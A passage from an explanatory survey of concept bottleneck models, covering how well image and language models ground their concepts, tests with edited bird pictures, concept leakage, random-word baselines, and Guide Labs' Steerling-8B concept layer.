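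The results for shapes are harder to interpret. The ordinary model fails the strict test completely but does very well when regions are covered. These results are compatible because the strict test finds carefully chosen patterns that may never occur in a real picture, so it shows that something outside the region can control the score, but not that it usually does. The two newer models do better on the strict test but barely distinguish between covering the relevant shape and covering an irrelevant one. Raman and colleagues recommend these newer designs, but the covering test on shapes doesn't support that advice.

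### A blue jay with a yellow crown

Covering a bird's tail with a black patch produces an image unlike anything in the training data. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) instead made realistic pictures of known species with one attribute replaced. For example, a blue jay might have a yellow crown but be otherwise unchanged. A grounded model should detect the yellow crown and no longer detect a blue one.

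Image generators tend to ignore a request for a blue jay with a yellow crown and draw an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two pictures in parallel, one of the requested blue jay and one of a bird that normally has a yellow crown. The generator turns random noise into a picture by removing a little predicted noise at each step. Both pictures started from the same noise. In the early steps, the researchers averaged the two noise predictions wherever they were similar, which carried the yellow crown over to the blue jay. They gradually stopped averaging and discarded the second picture at the end.

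A vision-language model then checked the pictures, and the researchers kept the best 50 of 500 for each combination of species and attribute. People checked a sample and rejected unreliable combinations. The final set has 38,400 pictures of 33 species with 32 replacement attributes, 17 of which are among the usual 112 bird concepts.

| Who or what answered | Detects the new attribute | Still reports the removed one |
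|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 3% |
| Independent concept model | 41% | 48% |
| Joint concept model | 34% | 46% |
| Concept embedding model | 46% | 13% |
| Six models in CBM-Bench | 28–34% | 39–50% |

Bader and colleagues point out that every concept model detects the new attribute less often than a coin toss would, but a model can score low simply by predicting that most attributes are absent. One model, trained separately for each concept, detected 0.4% of the new attributes and never predicted a removed one. It is more informative to compare how often a model predicts the removed attribute with how often it predicts the new one. All six models in CBM-Bench predict the removed attribute more often.

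The concept embedding model of Bader and colleagues did much better here, but a model of the same design in CBM-Bench detected 33% of the new attributes and still reported 48% of the removed ones. Evidently, design alone does not determine how well a model is grounded.

Memorized lists of attributes can explain most of this. An encoder can fit the majority-vote labels, which are the same for every photograph of a species, perfectly by recognizing the species and looking up its list. Suppose such an encoder recognizes the species in 75% of new photographs and otherwise chooses a similar species that shares 85% of the attributes. Its concept accuracy is then

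$$0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.85 \approx 96\%$$

which is what the real models achieve. Given a blue jay with a yellow crown, this encoder would report a blue crown. Bader and colleagues show a model doing exactly this, with a concept list identical to that of an ordinary blue jay.

Joint and independent models trained on separate labels for each photograph still detected only 27% and 33% of the new attributes. These labels are unreliable, which may be part of the reason. When the species list includes one of the 17 attributes in the test, the label for an individual photograph agrees only 57.5% of the time.

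General vision-language models, which do not depend on the species lists, have a milder form of the same problem. They had to choose one option from each group of attributes, such as crown colour. Six of them chose the new attribute 39% to 47% of the time, compared with 9% for random guessing and 92% for people. They still chose the removed attribute 18% to 27% of the time.

The concept models might fail because the pictures are artificial. Bader and colleagues used only species for which a separate bird classifier had recognized all 20 generated test pictures, so the birds are realistic enough for at least one network to classify. Testing the concept models on generated birds without a replaced attribute would check this explanation more directly.

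### High accuracy from correlated concepts

A model can predict a concept without looking at it whenever other concepts give it away. Raman and colleagues state this as a theorem. Suppose a model already knows some concepts perfectly and has s clues about another one. A clue is a value of a known concept, such as "the belly is white". Each clue is present in at least a fraction β of the images, and when it is present, it gives the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. Then a predictor that uses only the known concepts can achieve an error rate of at most

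$$\epsilon \le \alpha + (1-\beta)^s$$

The first term covers misleading clues, and the second covers images without any clue. With ten clues, each present in 30% of images and right 98% of the time, the bound is 0.02 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 4.8%. The predictor would be at least 95% accurate without using the part in question.

The second term is correct only if the clues occur independently, which bird attributes rarely do. If all ten clues were present in the same 30% of images, the other 70% would have none. The formula is therefore more useful as an illustration than as an estimate for a real dataset, but the basic argument does not depend on it.

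Using such clues is sometimes reasonable. When a branch hides a bird's tail, an expert would also infer the tail's colour from the species, and the training labels reward a model for doing the same. But the explanation can then mislead, because a reader will take "white tail" to mean that the model detected a white tail in the image, when it may only mean that the bird resembles species with white tails. Correcting the score won't reveal the difference, because the head responds to the score in the same way wherever it came from.

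### Training changes that help

The most direct remedy is to train on data that break the correlations. Raman and colleagues varied how many combinations of concepts a model saw in training, then compared its scores for images in which a concept had the same true value. The largest differences between these scores shrank as the model saw more combinations. With half of the available combinations, the average largest difference was 0.06 for the shapes and 0.14 for birds and everyday objects. However, these differences don't measure grounding alone, because a grounded score can also vary when a part is hard to see.

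Putting more weight on the concepts in training does not seem to be enough. When Alshami and colleagues increased this weight, most models detected more of the replaced attributes but also marked more of the removed ones as present. That could happen if the models marked attributes as present more often regardless of the image.

A little information about where the parts are can help a great deal. Ramachandram (2026), in *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*, built a bird model with twelve attention maps, one for each body part. A fixed lookup assigns each concept to a part, so the score for wing colour can use only what the "wing" map selects from the picture. This doesn't force the "wing" map to select the wing, so Ramachandram added a penalty for the distance between the centre of each map and the position of the part, which people had marked with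 a point. The accompanying table shows how often the peak of a map fell on or next to the right point in test photographs.

| Training photographs with marked parts | Peak at the right part | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 86.4% |
| 27 | 52.8% | 88.5% |
| 269 | 65.6% | 88.8% |
| 5,394 (all) | 70.4% | 88.9% |

Marking the parts in only 27 photographs had a large effect on which image regions the model used, but a small effect on its species accuracy. The average AUC of its concept predictions also barely changed, from 73% without marked parts to 76% with all of them. Checking accuracy alone would have missed the improvement. The first row also shows that naming a component after a body part does not make it use that part of the image.

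The design only partly guarantees the link between concepts and parts, although Ramachandram describes it as guaranteed. The attention maps select from the output of a large pretrained image network, where the description of each patch can already contain information from the rest of the picture. A score computed only from the wing patches could therefore still depend on the head. Covering the head or changing the wing colour would test this.

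A model can also attend to the right part of an image and still leak information through its concept scores. The model in the table was trained to predict concepts and species jointly. When Ramachandram randomly corrupted half of the concepts, the model's species accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the continuous scores carry a lot of information beyond the concepts. A sequentially trained version lost nearly all its accuracy in the same test, so its predictions depended more on the concepts. However, its accuracy before corruption was lower, at 77% against 89%, and its attention peaked at the right part somewhat less often.

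A model can score an attribute incorrectly even when its attention map is centred on the right region. For one Tennessee warbler, the model incorrectly gave three concepts scores of at least 0.97, although its attention was centred on the right part of the bird each time.

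## Image concepts found automatically and named afterwards

Labelling concepts by hand is impractical for large image sets. The standard ImageNet collection has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, so labelling it at the bird data's rate of 312 attributes per photograph would take about 400 million judgements. A list of concepts fixed in advance can also be inadequate, as with the 40 part names for the 158 classes of PartImageNet.

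Two common methods avoid hand labelling. In one, a language model proposes concepts for an image-text model such as CLIP to score. In the other, a sparse autoencoder finds features in a trained image network, and a language model names them afterwards. Koh and colleagues warned that even if a direction in a trained network's activity predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to change the network's representation of that concept alone. Both methods avoid this problem by training a new head that receives only the concept scores.

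### Concepts proposed by a language model

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) start with a trained image network and leave it unchanged. They ask GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things most often seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then filter out phrases longer than 30 characters, near-synonyms of class names or of other concepts, and concepts that CLIP hardly detects in the training images.

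CLIP scores each remaining concept on every training image. A linear layer learns to imitate these scores from the network's output, with one unit per concept. Let q be a unit's values over the training images and p CLIP's scores for its concept, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training maximizes

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p) = \frac{q^3 \cdot p^3}{\lVert q^3\rVert\,\lVert p^3\rVert}$$

where the cube applies to each value separately. A value one standard deviation above average stays at 1, but one three standard deviations above becomes 27, so the images that show the concept most clearly dominate. The researchers drop any unit whose similarity on separate images is below 0.45. Finally, they train a linear head with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

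| Images | Concepts | Label-free model | Original network | Original network, sparse head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 86.4% | 88.8% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 65.1% | 70.1% | 58.3% |
| Birds | 211 | 74.3% | 76.7% | 76.0% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 2,202 | 43.7% | 48.6% | 38.5% |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 72.0% | 76.1% | 74.4% |

The bottleneck lowers accuracy by two to five percentage points, and building a model takes at most 20 hours on one graphics processor. A weakness of the method is that it uses CLIP both to produce the training scores and to check the result. The last filter can confirm that a unit follows CLIP's score for "orange streaks", but not that the score reflects whether an image contains them. Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, show a CLIP-based model that activated this concept for a belted kingfisher that had no orange streaks. They suspect this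 happens because CLIP matches whole images to texts without linking words to regions.

### Concepts taken from the network itself

A concept proposed from a class name may be useless for the images at hand. For skin lesions, language models suggested "warm to the touch" and "medical report". De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, therefore begin with what an image network has already learned. Their method, which MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* presented to general readers in March 2026, has five steps:

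1. The researchers fit a sparse autoencoder to the network's output, with at most four times as many units as the output has numbers. They discard units that are rarely active, as long as this barely affects the network's predictions.
2. GPT-4.1 names each unit from ten images that activate it strongly, with the responsible regions highlighted, and ten that do not activate it. Five of these ten closely resemble the active images, which pushes GPT-4.1 towards a specific name. It may not use class names. The researchers merge units whose names mean nearly the same thing.
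3. GPT-4.1 marks each concept as present or absent in about 1,000 images, looking at 25 at a time.
4. A new concept layer learns to predict these labels from the output of the unchanged network.
5. A sparse linear head learns to predict the class from the concept scores.

The autoencoder already gives every unit a value for every image, but De Santis and colleagues include the third and fourth steps because a name is only a hypothesis about what a unit does. The new layer is trained to predict the named concept instead of the unit's value. This makes its scores easier to trust as descriptions of the image, but the result is a new classifier and doesn't explain how the original one decides. The method therefore can't achieve the goal De Santis described to MIT News, "to be able to read the minds" of vision models.

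Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $44 for the 278 bird concepts and $424 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts.

To compare models fairly, De Santis and colleagues count how many concepts it takes to account for 95% of a class score. They multiply each concept's score by its weight, ignore the signs and add up the contributions, starting with the largest. If the contributions are 3.0, −1.5, 0.4, 0.05 and 0.05, their sizes total 5.0 and the three largest add up to 4.9, so the count is three. They then average the counts over all images and classes. The figure of five concepts per prediction is an average, though MIT News describes it as a limit, and the remaining concepts can still contribute a little.

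With an average of five, the accuracies are:

| Images | Concepts from the network | Label-free model | Original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 73.7% | 58.1% | 76.7% |
| Skin lesions | 72.8% | 61.4% | 79.4% |
| ImageNet | 72.2% | 62.2% | 76.2% |

Such short explanations are a hard test for the label-free model, which normally uses many more weights. It averages 71.1% on birds across settings from 5 to 30 concepts, much closer to the new method's 74.2%.

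The new concepts also seem easier to learn. On birds, the average AUC for predicting them was 90%, compared with 62% for a rival model with concepts from a language model. But an object detector had labelled the rival's concepts, so the difference may partly reflect the labeller. The AUC also only measures agreement with GPT-4.1, which makes mistakes. For example, it gave some features for moles names about skin tone, probably because it misread the highlighting.

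*Concepts from Representations* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to CLIP, then uses a language model to rate the named concepts. It keeps only those that are visible, help to tell classes apart and do not describe shortcuts such as the background. This removes "forest path" from the list of bird concepts, but the scores of the remaining concepts could still carry information about the forest.

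### Random words can work almost as well

Suppose a network describes each image with two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and the class depends only on whether a₁ is positive. Now choose two arbitrary directions, call them "handle" and "fifth", and compute the scores

$$s_{\text{handle}} = 2a_1 + a_2, \qquad s_{\text{fifth}} = a_1 + a_2$$

A linear head can subtract the second score from the first to get a₁ and classify every image correctly. Its explanation would be that "handle" outweighs "fifth". The same approach works for a network that outputs d numbers, since the scores along d random directions are almost always enough to recover all of them. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the concept names mean anything.

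Wang and Paschke turn this argument into a proposition about two designs. In an ordinary, flat bottleneck, the head receives all the concept scores at once. If a linear classifier can separate the classes using the network's d outputs, a number of random concepts proportional to d will very likely keep them separable. A concept flow model instead arranges the decisions in a tree, and each node uses its own concepts. One node might separate animals from vehicles and a later one cats from dogs. According to the proposition, each node needs its own set of random concepts, proportional in number to d, so a tree with m decision nodes needs m times as many in total.

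Wang and Paschke tested this with random dictionary phrases and a version of CLIP that outputs 512 numbers. On CIFAR-10, the flat model reached 90% accuracy with 64 phrases. A tree with four decision nodes reached 75% with 64 phrases in total, and the tree roughly matched the flat model when given four times as many. These results fit the proposition, but they also show that random phrases can give high accuracy even when there are far fewer than d of them. Even the tree's 75% is far above the 10% expected from guessing.

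They also compared equal numbers of random phrases and meaningful concepts. The flat model with meaningful concepts in this table is Labo, which gets its concepts from a language model.

| Images | Concepts | Flat, random | Flat, meaningful | Tree, random | Tree, meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 76.5% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 62.0% | 72.3% |
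| Birds | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 47.1% | 65.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 64.9% | 70.8% |

Meaningful concepts improve the flat model by less than three points over random phrases, except on birds. The tree gains more, mainly because it does worse with random phrases. Wang and Paschke interpret this as a sign that the tree relies more on meaning. In another of their experiments, the tree's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.3% with concepts picked at random from the language model's proposals, and 92.3% with the concepts whose scores best predicted the classes. Much of the advantage over random phrases may therefore come from choosing useful directions, regardless of their names.

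Using few concepts per prediction makes random words less effective, but only if the concept labels don't already reveal the class. De Santis and colleagues show this with the VLG-CBM pipeline, which assigns each concept to certain classes and labels it only in images of those classes. A concept labeled only in photographs of crows therefore identifies crows, whatever its name. With random words as concepts, VLG-CBM came close to the original network's accuracy on birds while using about 1.5 concepts per prediction.

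When De Santis and colleagues labelled concepts without regard to class, accuracy dropped sharply for both random and real concepts. Their method beat its random-word version when predictions used three to five concepts on average, but the two performed similarly with about ten or more. Random words still did much better than chance, so the researchers accept that limiting the number of concepts does not eliminate leakage.

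### Two linear layers collapse into one

In the label-free pipeline, a matrix W_c turns the network's output f(x) into concept scores, and a second matrix W_f turns the scores into class scores. Leaving out constant terms,

$$W_f\,(W_c\,f(x)) = (W_f W_c)\,f(x) = W f(x)$$

The whole model is thus a single linear classifier on the network's output. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) concludes that such models can bypass their concepts entirely. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a linear model reached more than 85% accuracy using random strings such as "yeoxs" or terms from Roman law as concepts.

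The equation alone doesn't prove that the concept list is irrelevant, because a list of only three concepts would severely restrict which matrices W are possible. But the lists are usually long. Tapli and colleagues used 2,500 random strings, more than the 2,048 numbers their image network outputs, so the strings could preserve nearly everything the head needed.

They put a ReLU between two linear layers in the concept encoder so that the encoder and head no longer reduce to one matrix. This lowers accuracy. A linear classifier applied directly to the network's output reached 91.3% on the 100 classes, while the non-linear concept model reached 82.3%. Training the head to also imitate the linear classifier's outputs raised the concept model's accuracy to 85.5%.

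This last model's accuracy fell by about 25 points, to roughly 60%, when random strings replaced the relevant concepts. The choice of concepts now matters, but 60% is still high for 100 classes and meaningless concepts. The ReLU prevents the two layers from merging, but the scores can still carry extra information. Training the head to imitate a classifier that never used the concepts may even encourage it to use that information. Tapli and colleagues say these models still need testing for leakage.

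They also propose a way to check a concept list before training. An image-text model scores the concepts on an image, and a softmax turns the 100 highest scores into shares p_k that add up to 1. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{100} p_k \ln p_k$$

The entropy of the concept scores reaches its maximum of about 4.61 when all 100 concepts score equally, and is lower when a few stand out. For the ImageNet subset, the average was 3.66 with relevant concepts, 4.50 with concepts about Roman law and 4.57 with random strings. For birds, the averages were closer together, at 4.31, 4.49 and 4.55 respectively. A low value is a good sign, but it doesn't show that the concepts that stand out are in the picture.

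### Does a feature have one meaning?

A feature found automatically may respond to several unrelated things, such as wheels and flowers. Such a feature is called polysemantic, and no short name describes it properly. In CBM-Bench, Alshami and colleagues compare two ways to measure how polysemantic a feature is. Both start with the 15 images that activate the feature most and an attribution map for each.

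The first is the concept polysemantic entropy score. A vision-language model describes the highlighted regions in short phrases, and similar phrases are merged. The score is the entropy of the resulting list, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so many different descriptions give a high score.

The second, the visual polysemanticity score, uses no words. DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, turns each highlighted region into a list of numbers. An algorithm then groups the 15 regions into two to six clusters. If the best clustering is distinct enough, the feature counts as polysemantic. A model's score is the share of its features that count as polysemantic.

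The two measures rank the same five models differently. The language-based score rates all five as highly polysemantic and places the Concept Foundation Model and MSAE among the worst, while the visual score places these two among the best. The table gives the visual scores on everyday photographs (COCO) and, for the three models that use sparse autoencoders, the number of features active in an average bird photograph.

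| Model | Polysemantic features, visual score | Active features per bird photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Foundation Model | 33% | 95 |
| D-CBM | 38% | – |
| MSAE | 39% | 256 |
| DN-CBM | 62% | 615 |
| SALF-CBM | 65% | – |

Alshami and colleagues blame the language-based score. Words can hide visual differences or miss fine details, and cutting out the highlighted regions can create misleading shapes. The formula may also contribute. When a feature has too few distinct descriptions, the calculation adds artificial ones that each count once, so even a feature described the same way 15 times doesn't score zero.

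User studies in the papers that introduced some of these models found that most features had a single meaning. Alshami and colleagues later asked 45 people to judge 60 features. These judgements correlated more strongly with the visual score (0.51, p = 0.023) than with the language-based score (0.18, p = 0.002).

This is not conclusive, because the researchers did not show that the difference between the correlations is statistically significant. The p-values also suggest that the two correlations come from samples of different sizes, so comparing them directly could be misleading. A correlation of 0.51 with p = 0.023 implies about 20 data points, while 0.18 with p = 0.002 implies about 300. A fair test would compute both scores for the same features and compare them with the same averaged judgements.

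Both scores are also based on only the strongest activations, so a feature that responds to wheels in its top 15 images could respond more weakly to many other things. Even if each feature has a clear meaning, a prediction is not readable when hundreds of features are active at once.

### When human concepts and learned features conflict

Features found automatically can also show that a human concept list is incomplete. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with people who navigate by their distances from the North and South Poles. On the Earth's surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other, but a diver who descends gets closer to both. The two concepts seem to contradict each other until someone adds a third, depth.

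To detect such conflicts, the researchers compare the directions that represent two human concepts with the direction of a sparse autoencoder feature. Let Z₁₂ be the similarity between the two concepts, and S₁ and S₂ their similarities to the feature. The three are frustrated if

$$\mathrm{sign}(Z_{12}) \neq \mathrm{sign}(S_1 S_2)$$

Suppose two concepts have a similarity of 0.4 to each other, and similarities of 0.6 and −0.5 to a feature. The concepts point in similar directions, but the feature points toward one and away from the other. The strength of this conflict is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the pair's frustration is the largest such value over all features.

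These similarities give more weight to directions that strongly affect the predictions of a separate, unrestricted network near its decision boundary. Ordinary similarities, which ignore the task, did not reliably detect frustration in the experiments. The weighted similarities cannot detect frustration when the unrestricted network is linear, because only one direction then affects its predictions, so every similarity is 1 or −1 and the signs never conflict.

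In 600 simulated datasets, concept models were less accurate when a hidden concept conflicted with the known ones than when it reinforced them. The unrestricted network's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two cases.

The researchers also tested the idea on photographs of gulls and terns. White upperparts and a gull-like shape tend to occur together in these birds, but a solid wing pattern is positively correlated with white upperparts and negatively correlated with a gull-like shape. A model trained without the wing pattern concept showed more frustration between the other two than a model trained on all three. A test on sarcastic headlines gave the same result, with positive and negative sentiment as the known concepts and emotional intensity as the missing one.

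The evidence from real data is weak. Both comparisons gave p = 0.0488 over ten rounds of cross-validation, and those rounds share most of their training data. The researchers also knew the missing concept in advance and had labels for it. In practice, someone would have to inspect the feature that causes the strongest conflict, work out what it represents, label it and retrain the model. The pipeline of De Santis and colleagues could help with naming and labelling.

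Some conflicts don't require a new concept. Two positively correlated properties can have opposite correlations with a third without contradiction, in which case the user's expectations may need to change. If the feature is the background, adding it to the list would show that the model relies on it, but training on more varied images would be a better remedy.

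## Language models: routing predictions through a sparse list of concepts

A language model, which learns to predict missing or upcoming text, needs a far longer list of concepts than an image classifier does. About a hundred attributes are enough to describe a bird, but the next word of a text may depend on tax law, sarcasm or the rules of a programming language. People can read a list that long only if few of its concepts are active at a time.

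Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position, the model computes a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Its last layer turns the hidden state into a score, or logit, for every token that could go there, and a higher logit makes a token more likely. Researchers can add concepts by training a new model with a concept layer just before the last layer, or by leaving an existing model unchanged and training a second model to represent its hidden states using a list of concepts.

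### A concept layer inside the model

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduced an eight-billion-parameter language model of the same name, trained with a concept layer from the start. The model fills in masked tokens in blocks instead of writing strictly from left to right, but the concept layer works with either kind of model. All the figures for the model come from Guide Labs.

Nobody could label a trillion tokens by hand, so Guide Labs had other models produce both the concept names and the labels. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes the procedure:

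1. The company cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of roughly 150 or 256 tokens. A language model gave each chunk about 10 to 15 free-form tags, such as "gaming" or "how-to".
2. An algorithm grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters. Guide Labs discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. Together with some labels for tone and other special categories, this gave 33,732 named concepts.
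3. A smaller model learned to assign these concepts to text and labelled all 11 billion chunks of the training data.

The labels match the text fairly loosely. When a language model rated their relevance from 1 to 5, concepts derived directly from the tags averaged 3.50, but those the smaller model assigned to new text averaged only 2.94. Guide Labs counts a rating of 2 as a success, meaning the concept is at least minimally present.

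The company also had people check the names. Nine annotators saw the words most characteristic of the text labelled with each of 100 concepts. They found a recognizable concept in 55% of their responses and incoherent or noisy words in 17%. In a second round, eight annotators rated how well different names fitted the words for 34 of the concepts, without knowing who or what had written each name. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72. This is good evidence that the names describe the labelled text, but it does not show that Steerling-8B's concept units respond to what the labels describe.

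### Three parts of one prediction

The hidden state h in Steerling-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers, and every concept has a learned vector of the same length. From h, one small network computes an activation k between 0 and 1 for each named concept. Another computes an activation u for each of 101,196 discovered concepts, which have no labels. Multiplying the activations by the concept vectors K and U gives a named part and a discovered part, and whatever these miss is the leftover ε:

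$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

The last layer multiplies this sum by a vector w_y for each possible token y, so the logit splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot w_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot w_y) + \varepsilon \cdot w_y$$

For example, if a concept for investing has an activation of 0.8, and the dot product of its vector and the vector for the token "stocks" is 2.5, the concept adds 2 to the logit of "stocks". In the final model, only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest discovered ones contribute to any token. When a version trained to follow instructions advised a user against putting all their savings into one stock, the top concepts included "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets", but also "Small Number Representations" and "Second-Person Address".

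The training loss rewards the model for predicting tokens and for matching the concept labels. It also pushes the discovered part to capture what the named part misses, while keeping the two uncorrelated. Training randomly drops some of the leftover so that the model does not depend on it.

The labels apply to whole chunks and don't show which words express a concept. Guide Labs therefore compares each label with the probability that concept c occurs at least once in the chunk:

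$$1 - \prod_{t}\left(1 - k_{c,t}\right)$$

A concept's score for a chunk is close to 1 if the concept is strongly active at a single token. But the score is also about 0.95 if 150 tokens each have an activation of 0.02, so training on chunk labels alone doesn't ensure that a concept activates at the right words. A later stage of training added a smaller set of text with labels for individual tokens.

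Discovered concepts are named afterwards, from the tokens whose logits they raise most. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples that include British spellings, words for "you" in six languages and broken Unicode characters. On the company's main measure of coherence, concepts named in advance mostly score between 0.35 and 0.45 and discovered ones between 0.20 and 0.30, though the two sets of scores overlap a lot. Since up to 128 of the 160 active concepts are discovered, a reader may have to rely mostly on names assigned afterwards.

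### How much flows through the concepts?

To measure how much of a prediction comes from the concepts, Guide Labs adds up the sizes of the three parts of the logit, ignoring their signs. Writing N, D and E for the named, discovered and leftover parts, the concept share is

$$\frac{|N| + |D|}{|N| + |D| + |E|}$$

The final model's average of 87.6% combines named and discovered concepts, so it could be just as high even if the named ones contributed almost nothing.

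A high share also doesn't mean that the concepts decide which token the model chooses. Suppose the logits of two candidates split like this:

| Token | Named | Discovered | Leftover | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stocks" | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| "bonds" | 4 | 3 | −1 | 6 |

The concept share is 87.5% for both tokens. The model assigns "stocks" about 7.4 times the probability of "bonds", because their logits differ by 2 and e² is about 7.4. That entire difference comes from the leftover, so the concepts may have narrowed the choice to financial words, but they played no part in choosing between these two. Computing the share from the difference between the leading candidates' logits would be more informative.

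### Is it still a bottleneck?

As Guide Labs points out, the three parts always add up to the original hidden state. The last layer therefore receives the same numbers as it would without the concept layer. Two texts with identical concept activations can still lead to different predictions, because their leftover parts can differ. Strictly speaking, Steerling-8B has no bottleneck, because its concept layer has a declared side channel and divides up the prediction without restricting it.

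Guide Labs had originally described a stricter design. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) rebuilt the hidden state from named and discovered concepts alone, so that "every prediction must go through concepts". They reported that such models learned almost as well as ordinary ones. That is hard to reconcile with a later Guide Labs experiment, which trained smaller models with and without the leftover part of the hidden state. The model without it predicted text clearly worse throughout. On HellaSwag, a test where a model picks the most plausible of four continuations, its accuracy levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the other model.

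The leftover may matter less after training. According to Guide Labs, removing it from the finished Steerling-8B has only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is encouraging, because without it the model would have a real bottleneck. However, a model that has lost information it needs to write good text can often still pick the right answer from a short list, so the company should also test free writing.

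Even without the leftover, the bottleneck could carry far more information than is needed to identify the next token. It has 134,928 concepts, about 33 times as many as there are numbers in the hidden state. Only 160 can be active at once, but the choice of which 160 could convey up to about 1,775 bits, not counting the strengths of the activations. Identifying one of the model's 100,281 possible tokens takes fewer than 17 bits. The list therefore has enough room to encode the next token in a way that has nothing to do with the concept names.

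To reduce this risk, Guide Labs often replaced the model's predicted activations for named concepts with the labels during the main part of training, so that the last layer would learn to use the labelled meaning. In a small test, a language model rated how well the tokens promoted by each concept fitted its name. The average rating stalled at about 2.6 out of 5 when the company phased out the replacements completely, compared with 3.7 when it kept half of them. The company still phased them out in the last stage of training Steerling-8B, because no labels are available when people use the model. The finished model was rated 3.77, so its concepts had not visibly drifted from their names. But none of the company's four measures of interpretability tests whether an activation carries more information than its label.

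Every concept activation is a term in the logit, so changing it changes the logit by a known amount. A sceptical forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, is therefore wrong, taken literally, to object that training on labels could make the model look interpretable even if the named concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. A better objection is that the effect may be small, or may not come from what the concept's name describes.

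Interventions can help answer that. Guide Labs steers the model by adding a concept's vector to the hidden states in several layers. A language model then rates, from 0 to 2, how strongly the concept appears in the text and how good the text is.

| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering, before special training | 1.07 | 0.97 |
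| Steering, final model | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering brings out the concept more strongly than a prompt does, but produces worse text. Before the special training, about a third of the concepts did not activate however strongly the researchers steered. The results show that many concept vectors point towards the topics they are named after. But the results don't isolate the effect of the named units, because steering an earlier layer can also affect the output through discovered concepts or the leftover.

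### The cost in benchmark scores

Guide Labs compares Steerling-8B with other openly available models of similar size. MMLU tests general knowledge, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and the average covers seven benchmarks.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
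| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

Steerling-8B beats LLaMA2 but is well behind the other models in the table. According to Guide Labs, the comparison models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. The table therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from the concept layer rather than from less training.

Guide Labs made a better comparison by training smaller models with and without the concept layer. It concludes that the layer makes text prediction slightly worse, by the same amount at every scale. But the models with the layer also had the leftover path, so their last layer still received the complete hidden state, which makes the small difference unsurprising. The trend is also uncertain. The fitted curves imply that, at a large enough scale, models with a concept layer would predict text better than those without one. Guide Labs suspects that the curves are too steep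 because the fixed list of concepts takes up most of the parameters in the smallest models (up to 89%, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B).

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that interpretability also improved with scale on the company's own measures. Larger models separated their concepts more cleanly, and more training data brought the models closer to human meanings. These measures do not settle the question of leakage.

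### Reading an existing model through sixteen concepts

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, did not change the model they wanted to understand, an existing chat model called Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained an encoder to turn its hidden states into a short list of concepts, and a decoder to answer questions about the model from that list. The decoder is the prediction head here, and what it predicts is Llama's behaviour. A prediction takes four steps:

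1. Llama reads a text, and the encoder takes the hidden state a for each token from one of Llama's middle layers.
2. The encoder scores 32,768 concepts for that token, keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero.
3. It converts the remaining scores into a new vector a′ of the same length as a.
4. The decoder, a copy of Llama with a small number of trainable changes, receives the new vectors and a question in ordinary words, and writes an answer.

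The second and third steps amount to

$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b)$$

where TopK keeps the 16 largest values. The decoder never receives the text or the original hidden states, so its answer can depend on them only through the active concepts. Unlike Steerling-8B, this design has a real bottleneck. But the bottleneck restricts only what the decoder can learn about Llama. Llama's own predictions don't pass through it.

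The encoder does not receive the question, so, as in SciNet, it has to produce a description that is useful for many different questions. If it received a question about the user's gender, it could just encode the answer.

Huang and colleagues first trained both parts on web text, which needs no labels. They gave Llama the first 32 tokens of each 48-token passage. The encoder compressed the hidden states for tokens 17 to 32, and the decoder predicted the last 16 tokens of the passage. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married.

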